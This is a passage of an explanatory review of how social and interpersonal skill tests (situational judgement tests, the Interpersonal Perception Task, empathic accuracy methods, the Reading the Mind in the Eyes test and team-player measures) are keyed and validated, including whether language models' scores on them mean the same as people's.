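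In *The validity of interpersonal skills assessment via situational judgment tests* (2012), Lievens and Sackett followed 723 Belgian medical students from their admission exam into employment. The students' scores on a video-based situational judgement test predicted their performance in internships seven years later and in their jobs nine years later. Adding these scores to cognitive test scores improved the predictions. Few studies of social tests follow people for so long.

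The number of people with useful records falls steeply over such a period. In four cohorts that Lievens describes, 4,538 candidates took the exam, but internship ratings were available for only 519 and job performance ratings for 104. None of the correlations he reports with internship or job performance exceeds .30, even after correction for range restriction. With 104 doctors, a correlation of .20 has a 95% interval from about .01 to .38, so the true relationship could be close to zero or fairly strong.

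A larger study, Lievens's *Adjusting medical school admission* (2013), started with 5,444 candidates. According to *Evaluating the validity of an integrity-based situational judgement test*, it found correlations of .08 to .21 between situational judgement test scores and later outcomes, including .15 for supervisors' ratings of job performance and .12 for a final practical exam for general practitioners. Cognitive tests predicted several other outcomes better.

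The tests predict best when the outcome resembles what they cover. In an earlier study by Lievens and Sackett, scores on a video-based test correlated at .35 with 145 first-year students' grades for interpersonal skills. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* (MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across 27 studies of tests in which applicants write or record their own answers and trained raters score them. The correlation averaged .22 over all 100 results, .32 for the 22 outcomes that most closely matched the test's content, and .17 for the other 78.

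Such reviews often include outcomes other than performance at work. Of MacIntosh and colleagues' 100 results, 41 concerned other selection assessments and 17 concerned evaluations in the workplace. MacIntosh works for a testing company, although most of the co-authors do not use such tests. A 2020 review of mostly fixed-response tests found a higher average correlation, .32, but individual results ranged from .04 to .72. *Insights into undergraduate medical student selection tools* criticises that review for combining supervisors' ratings with interviews, simulations and other situational judgement tests. Agreement between two situational judgement tests is weak evidence of how doctors treat patients.

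### Supervisors' ratings are judgements too

Most studies of job performance rely on ratings by supervisors, who are in some ways annotators themselves. Supervisors have better information than the experts who write a key, because they have usually seen the employee deal with real people for months and may know how some of those encounters ended. But they may also reward confidence, likeability or agreement with their own views.

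Supervisors' ratings are a weaker check on an expert key when the experts and the supervisors belong to the same profession. Suppose senior doctors share an idea of good bedside manner that patients don't find helpful. Candidates who share that idea will match the expert key, and their supervisors will later rate them highly. The test will predict the ratings even though the patients gain nothing. Correcting the correlation between test scores and ratings for unreliable ratings doesn't help, because the correction allows for disagreement among supervisors but not for mistakes they all make.

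An expert key can also serve as the standard against which another measure is checked. *Development and Validation of the Nurse Unit Manager Competency Scale (NUM‐CS)* (2026) compared nurse managers' ratings of their own competence with their scores on a 12-item situational judgement test with an expert key, and found a correlation of .31. The researchers called the test an external criterion, although they had developed it in the same study. The correlation shows that managers who rated themselves higher tended to agree more with the experts, but either group could be wrong about what works on a ward.

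Official records of conduct give a more independent check. *PREview scores and applicant conduct indicators* (Royal, Carpentieri and colleagues, 2026) compared such records with scores on PREview, a test for applicants to US medical schools. Medical educators and student affairs staff set the test's answer key by consensus. Among more than 77,000 applicants, 124 were under investigation during the application process, commonly for giving false or incomplete information. They scored 1.48 points lower on the nine-point scale than applicants with similar academic records. The gap was smaller for applicants with past misdemeanour convictions (0.48 points) and for those previously disciplined by a university or other institution (0.34 points).

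Royal and colleagues see the larger gap for current investigations as support for the test, because it is supposed to measure applicants' present readiness. But a large gap for past misconduct could also have been taken as support, so the pattern is weaker evidence than the 1.48-point gap itself. An open investigation is not a finding of guilt. The investigations also took place around the time of the test, so the study doesn't show that the scores predict anything. Royal and colleagues work for the association that owns PREview.

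The scores would be a poor way to identify the investigated applicants. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, about two in five of the investigated applicants scored 3 or lower, compared with one in six of the others. But investigations are so rare that only about one in 250 applicants with scores that low was under investigation.

Serious misconduct is also hard to study because it is rare. Researchers in Britain disagree about whether doctors' situational judgement scores predict disciplinary action. Sahota, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based appraisal of situational judgement tests (revisited)*, point out that the data in dispute include only 65 doctors who were disciplined. The average score of 65 people has a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations, so a study of this size would often miss a gap smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. A null result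 therefore couldn't rule out gaps as small as those in Royal and colleagues' data, which were 0.24 standard deviations for misdemeanours and 0.17 for past institutional action.

### Removing the situation

A test can predict job performance without measuring judgement about situations. In *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, Krumm, Lievens and colleagues checked this by randomly assigning people to see either complete items or items with the situation removed, leaving only the question and the four responses.

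In the first experiment, 436 students and working people took a widely used teamwork test with an expert key. In the second, 552 pilots answered ten items from each of three tests: the teamwork test, a test of judgement in flying that also had an expert key, and an integrity test with an empirical key.

| | Items | Average score with situations | Average score without situations | Expected score from guessing |
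|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and working people | 35 | 20.6 | 17.7 | 8.8 |
| Pilots | 30 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 7.5 |

Assuming that one response in four earns the point, people kept about three quarters of their advantage over guessing when they didn't know what the problem was. In the integrity test, for example, people can often tell which response is more honest without reading the story. In one item, Angie, an experienced shop assistant, tells a new colleague that most staff take clothes home and hands over a scarf. The possible responses include keeping the scarf and staying quiet, and telling Angie that you don't want to take home any clothes, now or ever.

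Krumm and colleagues found that seeing the situation made no significant difference for 43% to 71% of the items, depending on the experiment and on how strictly they tested each item. The situation may still have mattered for some of those items, because a small effect on one item is hard to detect. Small effects also add up over a whole test. Most of the total score didn't depend on seeing the situations, but seeing them raised it by about three points in both experiments, a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations in the first and 1.1 in the second.

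On two of the ten teamwork items, pilots chose the keyed response significantly more often when they couldn't see the situation. The details of the situation may have misled them, or may have given them a good reason to depart from a rule that usually works, in which case they lost marks for taking those details into account. The pilots' answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

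Krumm and colleagues found no clear difference between the three tests in how much the situation mattered, although they had expected it to matter most for flying. Even people who had never flown a plane averaged 5.3 out of 10 on the flying items, compared with 6.1 for the pilots. The situation mattered more when the responses referred to specific circumstances, such as how to involve a team in preparing urgent training material. In the second experiment, this pattern was clear only for the flying items.

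To find out how people managed without the situations, the researchers asked 40 other people to think aloud while answering the teamwork items. Participants chose the keyed response 63% of the time when they considered aloud whether a response was generally effective for teams, and 42% of the time otherwise. Comparing the responses with one another didn't significantly help. Relying on beliefs about good teamwork is a more defensible way to answer than T5-small's use of clues unrelated to conduct in Social-IQ.

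### Is general knowledge what the test should measure?

Lievens and Motowidlo (2015), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, accept much of this and argue that a situational judgement test measures general knowledge about which kinds of conduct are effective, and that this knowledge is why the scores predict performance. People learn from family, school and experience that helping a colleague usually works better than insulting one. Someone who knows many such rules will do well on the test and, if they act on them, at work.

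An employer who only wants to predict performance doesn't need to know whether applicants read the situations, and items without situations are cheaper to write. Krumm and colleagues cite research in which people rated the effectiveness of single actions, with no separate description of a situation, and their ratings predicted job performance. They suggest that short, generic items may be enough for selecting beginners, while tests for advanced staff should keep detailed situations. They present this as speculation, since nobody had properly compared the two kinds of test for these purposes.

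The reply is much weaker as a defence of the claim that the tests measure judgement about situations. Part of social skill is noticing when a general rule doesn't apply. Agreeing with people usually helps, but a nurse who sees a surgeon about to operate on the wrong leg should object at once. Someone who always chooses the pleasant response could score well on a test with few exceptions and then fail when one matters. In Messick's terms, the test would leave out an important part of the ability.

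There is evidence that people's understanding of a situation is worth measuring. Rockstuhl and colleagues (2015) asked test-takers to judge what was going on in a situation as well as how to respond. Test-takers' judgements of the situations predicted their peers' ratings of their performance, even after the researchers controlled for their judgements of the responses. Conventional tests never measure judgement of the situation directly, so an applicant can choose the right response after misunderstanding the problem.

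Coaching could also weaken a test of general rules. Applicants can learn in an afternoon to choose responses that are polite and fair and that involve the team. If they don't follow those rules at work, their scores will rise without their performance changing, and the correlation measured before coaching will overstate how well the new scores predict performance.

### The same score from a language model

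Language models are likely to do well on a test of general rules, because their training text includes a great deal of advice about how to treat people. On NICE, the benchmark with an expert-approved ranking of responses, five models matched that ranking more often than a small group of educated adults did. Even if people with high scores become better doctors and colleagues, the same may not be true of models.

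The human correlations can't support this conclusion. A correlation of .26 means that a person who scores two standard deviations above average on the test is expected to perform about half a standard deviation above average on the job. This forecast comes from a line that researchers fitted to data from people. Anyone can put a model's score into the same equation, but the data included no models.

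The equation works for people because the causes of a good score also tend to affect what they do at work. An applicant who copied a friend's answers would get the same score, but an employer would have no reason to expect the same performance. Lievens and Sackett's analysis supported a causal chain in which students who knew more about interpersonal behaviour behaved better in their internships, and those who did so later behaved better in their jobs. A model might know the best response without giving it. For example, it could recognise the best response to a patient who refuses painkillers, but give her the scientific evidence instead when she raises the subject halfway through a long conversation.

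The test also leaves out abilities that vary little among people but may vary a lot among models. Nearly every medical student remembers yesterday's conversation with a patient and knows which patient is in the room, so the test can predict who will become a good doctor without measuring these abilities. A model that lacks them could get a perfect score and still perform badly at work.

It is also less clear what a model's score describes than what a person's does, because developers can change a model's behaviour with a few lines of instructions. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, examined this with situational items about police work. They had models answer as invented officers with different backgrounds and styles, such as a "Tough Cop" or a "Problem Solver", and collected about four million answers. The assigned characters changed the answers systematically,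 and the changes were stable when the researchers repeated the test. A score therefore describes a model with a particular set of instructions, and a company that changes the instructions needs to test the model again.

Psychologists in this study wrote 20 scenarios with six reasonable responses each, and a language model then produced variations on the scenarios. Each response is labelled with the trait it expresses, taken from the six in HEXACO, a standard theory of personality. Someone who chooses the response labelled as conscientious gets a higher score for conscientiousness, but no response counts as the correct way to handle the incident. This avoids having to decide which response is best, but the scores don't show which one would work.

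Yost and colleagues compared the models' trait scores with their results on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and EmoBench, which tests emotional intelligence in language models. The trait scores correlated with these results more strongly than scores from ordinary personality questionnaires did. This is useful evidence that the models' answers reflect consistent tendencies, but it only compares answers across tests, and most of the results come from a single small model, Gemma-3-4B. The paper notes that situational judgement tests have strong predictive validity for real-world performance, but that evidence comes from people. A correlation with two other benchmarks doesn't show that the tests predict how well a model would advise a police officer.

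Researchers could check the test directly by giving it to many models and recording how well each one handled real work, such as resolving customers' complaints. Detecting a correlation of .26 reliably would take about 114 reasonably independent models. Most companies' models are versions of one another or learned from similar text, so it may be hard to find enough. A simpler experiment would need only one model. Researchers could take common complaints, have the model send either the response that experts keyed as best or the runner-up, chosen at random, and ask the customers a week later whether the problem was solved. This would test the key itself. The studies of human job performance didn't do that, because they compared people's total scores with ratings and didn't assign anyone a response.

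## Tests keyed to facts about the people shown

Supervisors' ratings of employees are still opinions, but some questions about people have answers that anyone can look up, such as whether a woman is a child's mother or which of two players won a game. In 1989, the psychologists Mark Costanzo and Dane Archer published a test made up entirely of such questions, the Interpersonal Perception Task (IPT). Because the people in the IPT are real, its designers only had to find out the facts about them, whereas the MSCEIT 2's veridical scoring needs a panel to judge what research implies about an invented character.

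### The Interpersonal Perception Task

The IPT is a videotape of 30 scenes in which people talk about themselves or interact without a script. Each scene comes with a multiple-choice question about kinship, intimacy, status, competition or deception. Viewers might have to say which of two adults is a child's parent, or who won a game. A shorter version, Archer and Costanzo's *The interpersonal perception task-15 (IPT-15)*, keeps 15 of the scenes.

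Some questions have two options and others have three, so guessing is right 50% or 33% of the time. To compare the IPT with other tests, Hall, Andrzejewski and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of judging others' traits and states*, converted all scores to what they would be with two options:

converted accuracy = P(k − 1) / (1 + P(k − 2))

P is the share of correct answers and k is the number of options. Guessing scores .50 on this scale however many options there are. The IPT's average, based on norms for both versions, is .68, equivalent to about 52% correct on three-option questions. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, this average means they know about 36% of the answers on two-option questions and about 27% on three-option ones.

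The average score on the Interpersonal Perception Task (IPT) is low for a test of this kind. The Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity, in which a woman acts out situations such as ordering food in a restaurant, averages .79. Pictures of Facial Affect, a set of photographs, averages .98, but it uses posed expressions that people had judged very consistently in earlier trials, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Hall and colleagues suggest the IPT is harder because its scenes are less emotional or because the behaviour in them is spontaneous. They think spontaneous behaviour gives a better idea of how accurate people are in daily life.

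A factual key also lets us check how accurate a majority vote would have been. Costanzo and Archer gave the IPT to 438 people, who did better than chance on 28 of the 30 scenes. On a two-option question, beating chance means that most people were right, so a majority vote would usually have matched the factual key. With three options, a group can beat chance and still favour a wrong answer. This is some of the best evidence for consensus keys, at least for large groups and questions like these.

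Small panels would do worse. If each of five voters has a 68% chance of being right on a two-option question, the majority will be wrong about 19% of the time. Lies are even harder to judge, and Hall and colleagues cite a review of 292 groups of people who tried to tell lies from the truth, with an average accuracy of 54%. At that rate, a panel of five would choose the wrong answer about 43% of the time.

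Asking annotators how sure they are may not help much in identifying which answers are correct. Patterson, Foster and Bellmer (2001), in *Another Look at Accuracy and Confidence in Social Judgments*, gave the IPT-15 to 241 people and found no significant overall relationship between accuracy and confidence.

### True answers that viewers can't work out

A fact makes a poor test question if nothing in the scene points to it. Costanzo and Archer had three coders search every scene for behaviour that earlier research had linked to the scene's subject. In all but one scene, the coders found enough of this behaviour to allow a correct interpretation.

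The check was also meant to detect unusual behavior by the people on the tape. If the loser of a game grins throughout the scene and the winner looks miserable, the key is still correct, but viewers who know how winners usually behave are more likely to get the question wrong than viewers who guess. A designer could remove every scene that most viewers get wrong, but popular opinion would then determine which scenes were in the test, even though the facts still determined each answer. The test would also lose the questions that only very perceptive people can answer.

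Viewers can also reach the right answer without understanding the interaction. They might match a child to a parent by the shape of their noses, or pick up a verbal giveaway. Archer and Robin Akert checked for verbal giveaways in 1977 with the IPT's predecessor, the Social Interpretations Task. Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, report that Archer and Akert gave some people only a typed transcript and concluded that the words did not contribute to accuracy. Guo and colleagues later ran a similar check on Social-IQ by withholding the video, and the result was much worse for that benchmark.

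### One ability or several?

Spotting a lie and recognising a parent may be quite different skills. If they are, an IPT total combines skills that should be measured separately, even though every keyed answer is true. But separate scores would not be much use in the 15-scene version, which averages only three scenes for each of the five subjects.

So few questions also make the total score noisy. Someone who guesses on 15 two-option questions has about a 15% chance of getting at least 10 right, and the average viewer gets roughly 10. With 30 questions, the chance of getting at least 20 right by guessing is about 5%.

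Evidence that IPT scores reflect social skill is mixed. In Costanzo and Archer's research, friends saw people with higher scores as more socially skilled. The scores also correlated with self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to the setting, but not with eyesight or Machiavellianism.

In *Exploring the Validity of the IPT-15*, Lindvall (2008) tried to repeat the result for friends' opinions with 54 psychology students and 122 of their acquaintances. The students' IPT-15 scores did not correlate significantly with their acquaintances' ratings of how sensitive they were to other people, with a test of recognising very brief facial expressions, or with verbal intelligence.

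A sample of 54 is too small to settle the matter, because a correlation has to reach about .27 to be statistically significant. The IPT-15 was also less reliable than in previous studies, and unreliable test scores weaken correlations just as unreliable supervisors' ratings do. The lower reliability also makes it hard to interpret the lack of correlation with verbal intelligence. The IPT may measure something other than intelligence, which the George Washington test was not shown to do, or its scores may be mostly noise.

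The acquaintances may also have been wrong. Their ratings of the students' sensitivity correlated with the students' agreeableness and neuroticism, so they may have been judging personality as much as perceptiveness. Because the test's answers are verifiable and the ratings are opinions, a low correlation between test scores and ratings is weak evidence against the key. But it leaves the IPT without solid evidence that high scorers are unusually good at understanding others.

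### Asking people what they thought and felt

There is no record of a passing thought to look up, so the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues took the key from the person who had it. Ickes calls the ability to infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings "empathic accuracy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* describes a typical experiment, in which researchers film two people in a natural setting such as a waiting room. The method then has three steps:

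1. Each person watches the recording and stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, which they write down.
2. The other person watches the same recording and guesses what their partner was thinking or feeling at each of those points. In another version, strangers make the guesses.
3. Independent raters compare each guess with the original report and score how similar they are.

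Hall and Schmid Mast used the version with strangers. They filmed pairs of students arguing for eight minutes about the most influential films of the past ten years. In each pair, the student who got more of their choices onto a final list won $2. Afterwards, the students reported only the thoughts and feelings they distinctly remembered having during the discussion. The researchers picked 16 excerpts, averaging 28 seconds, that each ended just as one of six students had a thought or feeling they later reported. Another 197 students guessed what each thought or feeling was, and two trained coders scored each guess from 0 to 2.

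At the end of one excerpt, the student had reported being "BORED!" A guess that the student was interested got 0 points, "calm, just listening; no emotion" got 1, and a guess that included being uninterested, bored and uncomfortable got 2.

The average score was 6.87 out of 32. To find out how much of this was luck, the researchers shuffled the answers of 17 participants, so that the coders compared each guess with a report from the wrong moment. The shuffled answers still scored 1.89, presumably because some guesses fit many moments in an argument. Participants did much better than chance, but they missed most of what the students reported.

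Some participants saw the full video, while others had only the sound, a transcript or the silent picture. The table gives average scores out of 32 for people asked to infer both thoughts and feelings, the usual instruction, and for people asked to infer only thoughts or only feelings.

| What participants received | Thoughts and feelings | Thoughts only | Feelings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 9.06 | 7.29 | 9.00 |
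| Sound only | 8.86 | 7.11 | 7.94 |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 6.41 | 6.38 |
| Silent video | 4.15 | 4.70 | 5.38 |

Under the usual instruction, seeing the students made no significant difference to the accuracy of people who could already hear them. People who heard the students were significantly more accurate than people who only read what they said, so tone of voice seems to help. But people who watched the full video and people who read the transcript largely did well on the same excerpts. The correlation between the two across the 16 excerpts was .90, compared with .33 between full video and silent video. Empathic accuracy, at least in conversations like these, is largely the ability to work out what people are thinking from what they say.

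### Memory, honesty and the raters

A student's own report of boredom is better evidence than a stranger's vote, but it can still be wrong. People may leave out a thought that embarrasses them, and they can't report one they have forgotten. They also write their reports while watching themselves on tape, and Hall and Schmid Mast point out that the students may partly reconstruct their thoughts from what they hear themselves say. The key would then favour viewers who pay attention to the words, and some of the transcript's apparent value would come from the way researchers collect the reports. Hall and Schmid Mast don't think this is very likely, since the students had clear instructions to report only what they remembered, but they can't rule it out.

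Annotators also score the responses. Their job is easier than an ordinary annotator's, because they only decide whether two short texts mean much the same thing. In Hall and Schmid Mast's study, the two coders' total scores correlated at .86, and the median correlation for single excerpts was .80.

But two coders can agree this closely because they are equally generous towards vague answers. It is debatable whether someone who wrote "no emotion" deserves half marks for recognising boredom, and the student who was bored has no part in the scoring. The scoring may also reward hedging, since the guess that got full marks for that excerpt named several states and only one had to match. Having the people who wrote the reports score a sample of the guesses would be a good check.

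### Self-rated empathy and relationships

People who say they are empathic aren't generally more accurate. Zaki (2008) studied this with a related method, in which viewers continuously rate how another person feels. Viewers' ratings of their own tendency to share others' emotions predicted their accuracy only when the person they were watching was expressive. A score therefore depends on who is in the video as well as on who is watching. As with the IPT, a better key wouldn't solve the problem of missing cues.

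Accuracy is not reliably associated with better relationships either. Hittner and Haase (2021) cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Sened and colleagues that found a small positive link, on average, between accuracy and relationship satisfaction, though individual results ranged from positive to negative. They also mention studies that linked greater accuracy to anxiety, to burnout and to depression in men. *Does empathic accuracy pay off* (Blanke, 2016) likewise describes inconsistent findings on whether people who score higher on empathy tests are better adjusted socially.

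Whether accuracy helps a relationship seems to depend on what people find out. Le (2020), in *The distinct effects of empathic accuracy for appeasement and dominance emotions*, reports that accuracy about negative emotions tends to go with greater satisfaction in couples, but that accuracy undermined closeness when it revealed a partner's threatening thoughts and feelings. For example, someone who correctly senses that their partner is attracted to a friend should be scored as accurate, but may be less happy as a result.

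Relationship satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether the answer key is right, though it is a reasonable test of whether accuracy is good for couples. Accuracy seems to help slightly, on average, but even that may overstate the benefit, because couples who get on well may pay more attention to each other and so become more accurate.

### Language models that read the transcript

If words carry most of the useful information, a language model should be able to judge emotions well from transcripts alone. Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. The models judged the speakers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students, some of whom read the same transcripts while others watched the videos with sound. The result held for positive and negative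 emotions separately.

Oded and colleagues conclude that words alone can be enough for accurate judgements of emotion and that people may not make full use of them. Their result is more informative than a high score on a test like Social IQa because the stories came from real people describing things that had happened to them. It also contrasts with Li and colleagues' social media study, in which neither language models nor outside annotators matched the writers' own labels well. A whole story about an emotional event probably gives a reader much more information about the person's feelings than a short post does.

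Matching people is not necessarily a high standard, though. In Hall and Schmid Mast's harder task, people who saw and heard everything got less than a third of the available points. Autobiographical stories also suit a model that works from text, because the speaker is trying to explain what happened. A model that does well on them could still fail at the IPT, where the words contain few clues and viewers have to notice how people behave towards one another.

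## Reading the Mind in the Eyes: an agreed key compared with effects on teams

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test uses magazine photographs of strangers. Unlike the students in Hall and Schmid Mast's videos, who could report what they had been thinking, the people in these photographs left no record of what they thought or felt. More than 1,500 studies have nevertheless used the test. Economists have also randomly assigned people to teams and compared their test scores with the teams' results, a check that has been done for few social tests.

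Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published the current version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test in 2001 for research on autism. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of 19 men and 17 women, cropped so that only the eyes show. Each comes with four words, and the test-taker picks the one that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. In one item the words are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", and the keyed answer is "distrustful". *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a survey of such tests, notes that test-takers also get a glossary.

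### How a word became the key

The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an article by critics of the test, describes how the test's creators set the answer key. For each photograph, they chose a correct word and three wrong ones, then tried the item on eight judges. The item passed if at least five judges picked the keyed word and no more than two picked the same wrong word. If it failed, the creators changed the words and tried it on a new panel. They continued until they had 40 items.

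An item can easily pass an eight-person panel by luck. If 40% of people favour the keyed word and the rest are evenly divided among the other three, the item would still pass about 16% of the time. But the creators then gave all 40 items to 225 people and kept the 36 for which at least half chose the keyed word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one. If 40% of people favour a word, at least half of a group that size would choose it only about once in a thousand attempts.

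The key therefore records fairly reliably which word British volunteers preferred. Neither check could detect a photograph that the creators and the volunteers misread in the same way. For example, the person in the photograph whose keyed answer is "distrustful" may have been short-sighted or following the photographer's instructions.

The preferences also vary between groups. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) applied the creators' own rule to nine large samples of English-language test-takers. In each of the six samples with full records of people's answers, two to four items had a wrong word that more than a quarter of people chose. One item keyed "cautious" broke the rule in six of the nine samples. In a study in China, more than 60% of people chose a word that the test counts as wrong on one item and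 fewer than 30% chose the keyed one. The researchers changed the key for that item, although what the person in the photograph felt can't have depended on where people took the test.

### The same photographs without the words

In 2019, Betz, Hoemann and Barrett showed people the test's photographs and had them describe the mental states in their own words. Fewer than 10% of the answers meant roughly the same as the key, whereas about 70% of answers match the key on the ordinary multiple-choice version.

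Some of this drop is unsurprising, because it is easier to recognise "despondent" in a list than to think of it. But telling a good mood from a bad one doesn't require a large vocabulary, and only about 40% of the answers matched the key on whether the feeling was positive, negative or neutral. Guessing among three equally common categories would give 33%.

People's answers evidently depend largely on which four words they are offered. The Transmitter's article describes a 2011 study in which people rated how positive or negative each photograph looked. On average, they rated the "distrustful" photograph as positive, although all four words offered for it are negative. People who choose "distrustful" may just find it the least bad of the four. As with Social IQa, agreement on the best option doesn't mean that people would accept that option by itself.

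Choosing between words like these also takes verbal skill. In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) built a short form of the test and found that its scores were strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately related to emotion perception. The George Washington test had the same weakness in the 1930s.

### The critics and the defence

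In *Construct validity evidence reporting practices for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2023), Wendy Higgins and three colleagues reviewed 1,461 studies that had used the test. They looked for six kinds of evidence of construct validity, such as whether people get similar scores on another day and whether scores agree with those on related tests. They found none of the six in 63% of the studies. Only 13 studies had examined whether the items measure one ability, and all 13 found a poor fit, left out information needed to judge the fit, or both.

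The nine-sample study was partly meant to fill that gap. Its samples ranged from 558 to 9,267 people. In the typical sample, the average correlation between two items was .12, so doing well on one photograph only weakly predicted doing well on another. Reliability ranged from .55 to .85 and fell below the usual minimum of .70 in three samples, even though 36 items is a lot for a test of this kind. Neither a single ability nor separate abilities for positive, negative and neutral states explained the answers well in any sample.

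Murphy and Hall (2024), in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, defended the test and took a more favourable view of the existing evidence than the review had. They argued that the review had confused poor reporting with poor validity, and had relied too much on how the items relate to one another and too little on how the scores relate to other variables. Higgins and her co-authors rejected their arguments in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024).

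Murphy and Hall are right that failing to report a test's reliability doesn't show that the test is unreliable. Their other objection is also reasonable, because loosely related items can add up to a score that predicts something useful. But the defence then depends on what the scores predict, and some of the usual evidence is weak. For example, *Do Adults with High Functioning Autism or Asperger Syndrome Differ in Empathy* argues that the test must capture core features of autism because it distinguishes autistic from non-autistic adults. This is circular, because researchers have also used autistic people's low scores as evidence that they have difficulty understanding other minds. It would be better to compare the scores with a result that doesn't depend on any theory of what they measure.

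### Crediting people for what their teams achieve

Weidmann and Deming found such a result in an experiment reported in *Team Players* (2020), which was published in *Econometrica* in 2021. They measured how much a person improves a team's performance beyond what that person's own skill at the task would predict. This adjustment is needed because a chess grandmaster, for example, would improve any chess team without necessarily being a good teammate.

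The method has four steps:

1. Each person does a set of tasks alone.
2. The researchers assign people at random to several teams, which do similar tasks together.
3. They use the members' individual scores to predict each team's result.
4. They subtract the prediction from the actual result, and average this difference over all of a person's teams.

In symbols, with scores in standard deviations:

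team's result = *a* × (sum of members' individual skills) + difference

person's team-player score = average difference over that person's teams

The researchers estimate *a*, the weight on individual skill, from the data, and also allow for whether teammates already knew each other.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each join four teams. Zero is an average result.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Average |
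|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's teams, predicted | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Ana's teams, actual | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.25** |
| Ben's teams, predicted | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Ben's teams, actual | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Difference | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | **0.00** |

Ben's teams do better than Ana's, but only as well as their members' skills predict. Ana's teams do better than predicted, so she gets the higher team-player score.

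One team wouldn't be enough, because all three members would share the same difference and nobody could tell who caused it. Random assignment matters too, because if Ana chose her own teams, her results might come from picking good teammates instead of working well with them.

Chance still has a large effect on Ana's score after four teams. If everything other than Ana moves a team's result by about 0.6 standard deviations, the average over four teams has a standard error of 0.3, which is larger than her score of 0.25. The method can show that some people make better teammates than others with far fewer teams per person than it needs to show that Ana is one of them.

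### Team players and their eyes-test scores

Weidmann and Deming's final sample was 255 people from a Harvard participant pool, who worked in 343 teams of three on three kinds of task. In the first, a team had 40 seconds to memorise 12 words, six images and two stories. In the second, the members shared 15 guesses to find the highest point of a hidden mathematical function. The third was a set of visual pattern puzzles. All three tasks have right answers or measurable results, so no annotator or supervisor had to rate anyone's social skill.

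A person one standard deviation above average as a team player raised the team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average team from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. This is about 60% of the effect of individual skill at the task. To check that the team-player effect wasn't due to chance, the researchers simulated 5,000 random allocations of people to teams, and fewer than 3% gave a larger effect.

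The participants had also answered 26 of the 36 items on the eyes test. Their scores on it correlated at .17 with their team-player scores. IQ correlated at only .05, and none of the three personality traits measured correlated significantly. The link with the eyes test remained when the researchers controlled for IQ, personality, age, gender and education. The correlation is small, partly because the team-player scores are so noisy.

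The researchers also held back a code-breaking task, which 85 teams completed, to test whether team-player scores from the other tasks predicted performance on it. The planned analysis gave a positive but non-significant estimate (0.15 standard deviations, p = .16). Teams with at least one very good team player did significantly better, but the researchers chose that comparison afterwards and set the cut-off for "very good" somewhat arbitrarily.

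It isn't clear how team players help. In the memory task, 92% of teams gave each member a different kind of material to memorise, so teammates could hardly help one another remember it. People still recalled slightly more of their own material (0.09 standard deviations) when their teammates had higher eyes-test scores. Teams with a very good team player were also less likely to hand in the pattern puzzles early (6% compared with 12%). Weidmann and Deming suggest that good team players get others to try harder.

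Random assignment supports the conclusion that people with high eyes-test scores improve their teams. But nobody can randomly assign the ability to read eyes, so something else high scorers share could be responsible. Vocabulary is an obvious candidate, given Olderbak and colleagues' findings, although participants could look up the emotion words in an online dictionary. People who find the right word for a photograph may also be good at explaining a plan. Controlling for IQ wouldn't remove differences in verbal skill, because the IQ test used visual patterns.

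### Faces with nobody behind them

A later experiment found a stronger link with a different test, Perceiving AI Generated Emotions (PAGE). To make the test, Weidmann and Xu asked DALL-E 2, an image generator, for faces showing particular emotions, such as "a 30 year old Asian man showing pride" (*Measuring Emotion Perception Ability Using AI-Generated Stimuli*, 2025). They then had 500 people label the images by choosing from 25 emotions, and at least 100 people labeled each image. An image passed if the most common answer was the emotion in the prompt. Of 150 images, 40 passed, and 35 are in the final test, which offers six emotions for each face.

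The key is therefore the emotion the designers asked for, confirmed by a vote. The eyes test shows real people who felt something, though nobody knows what. A generated face, like Ash, belongs to no one, so there is no real feeling for the key to match. PAGE can test only whether people recognise what an expression usually conveys.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, gave PAGE to 249 people and then had each lead six randomly assigned teams of three human followers. The teams solved hidden-profile puzzles, in which nobody has enough information to find the answer alone. In one, the team has to identify a fish from five species. One clue is that the fish has no yellow spotted scales, which rules out the Yellowfish. Another is that Greenfish migrate to find food, which doesn't help. Some clues are known to everyone and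 others to only one person. Followers can talk only to the leader, by text, so the leader has to draw out the useful clues and combine them. The leader then divides 100 points among the five species. If the clues rule out three and leave two equally likely, the perfect answer is 50 points for each.

Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Leaders' PAGE scores correlated at .45 with how well their human teams did.

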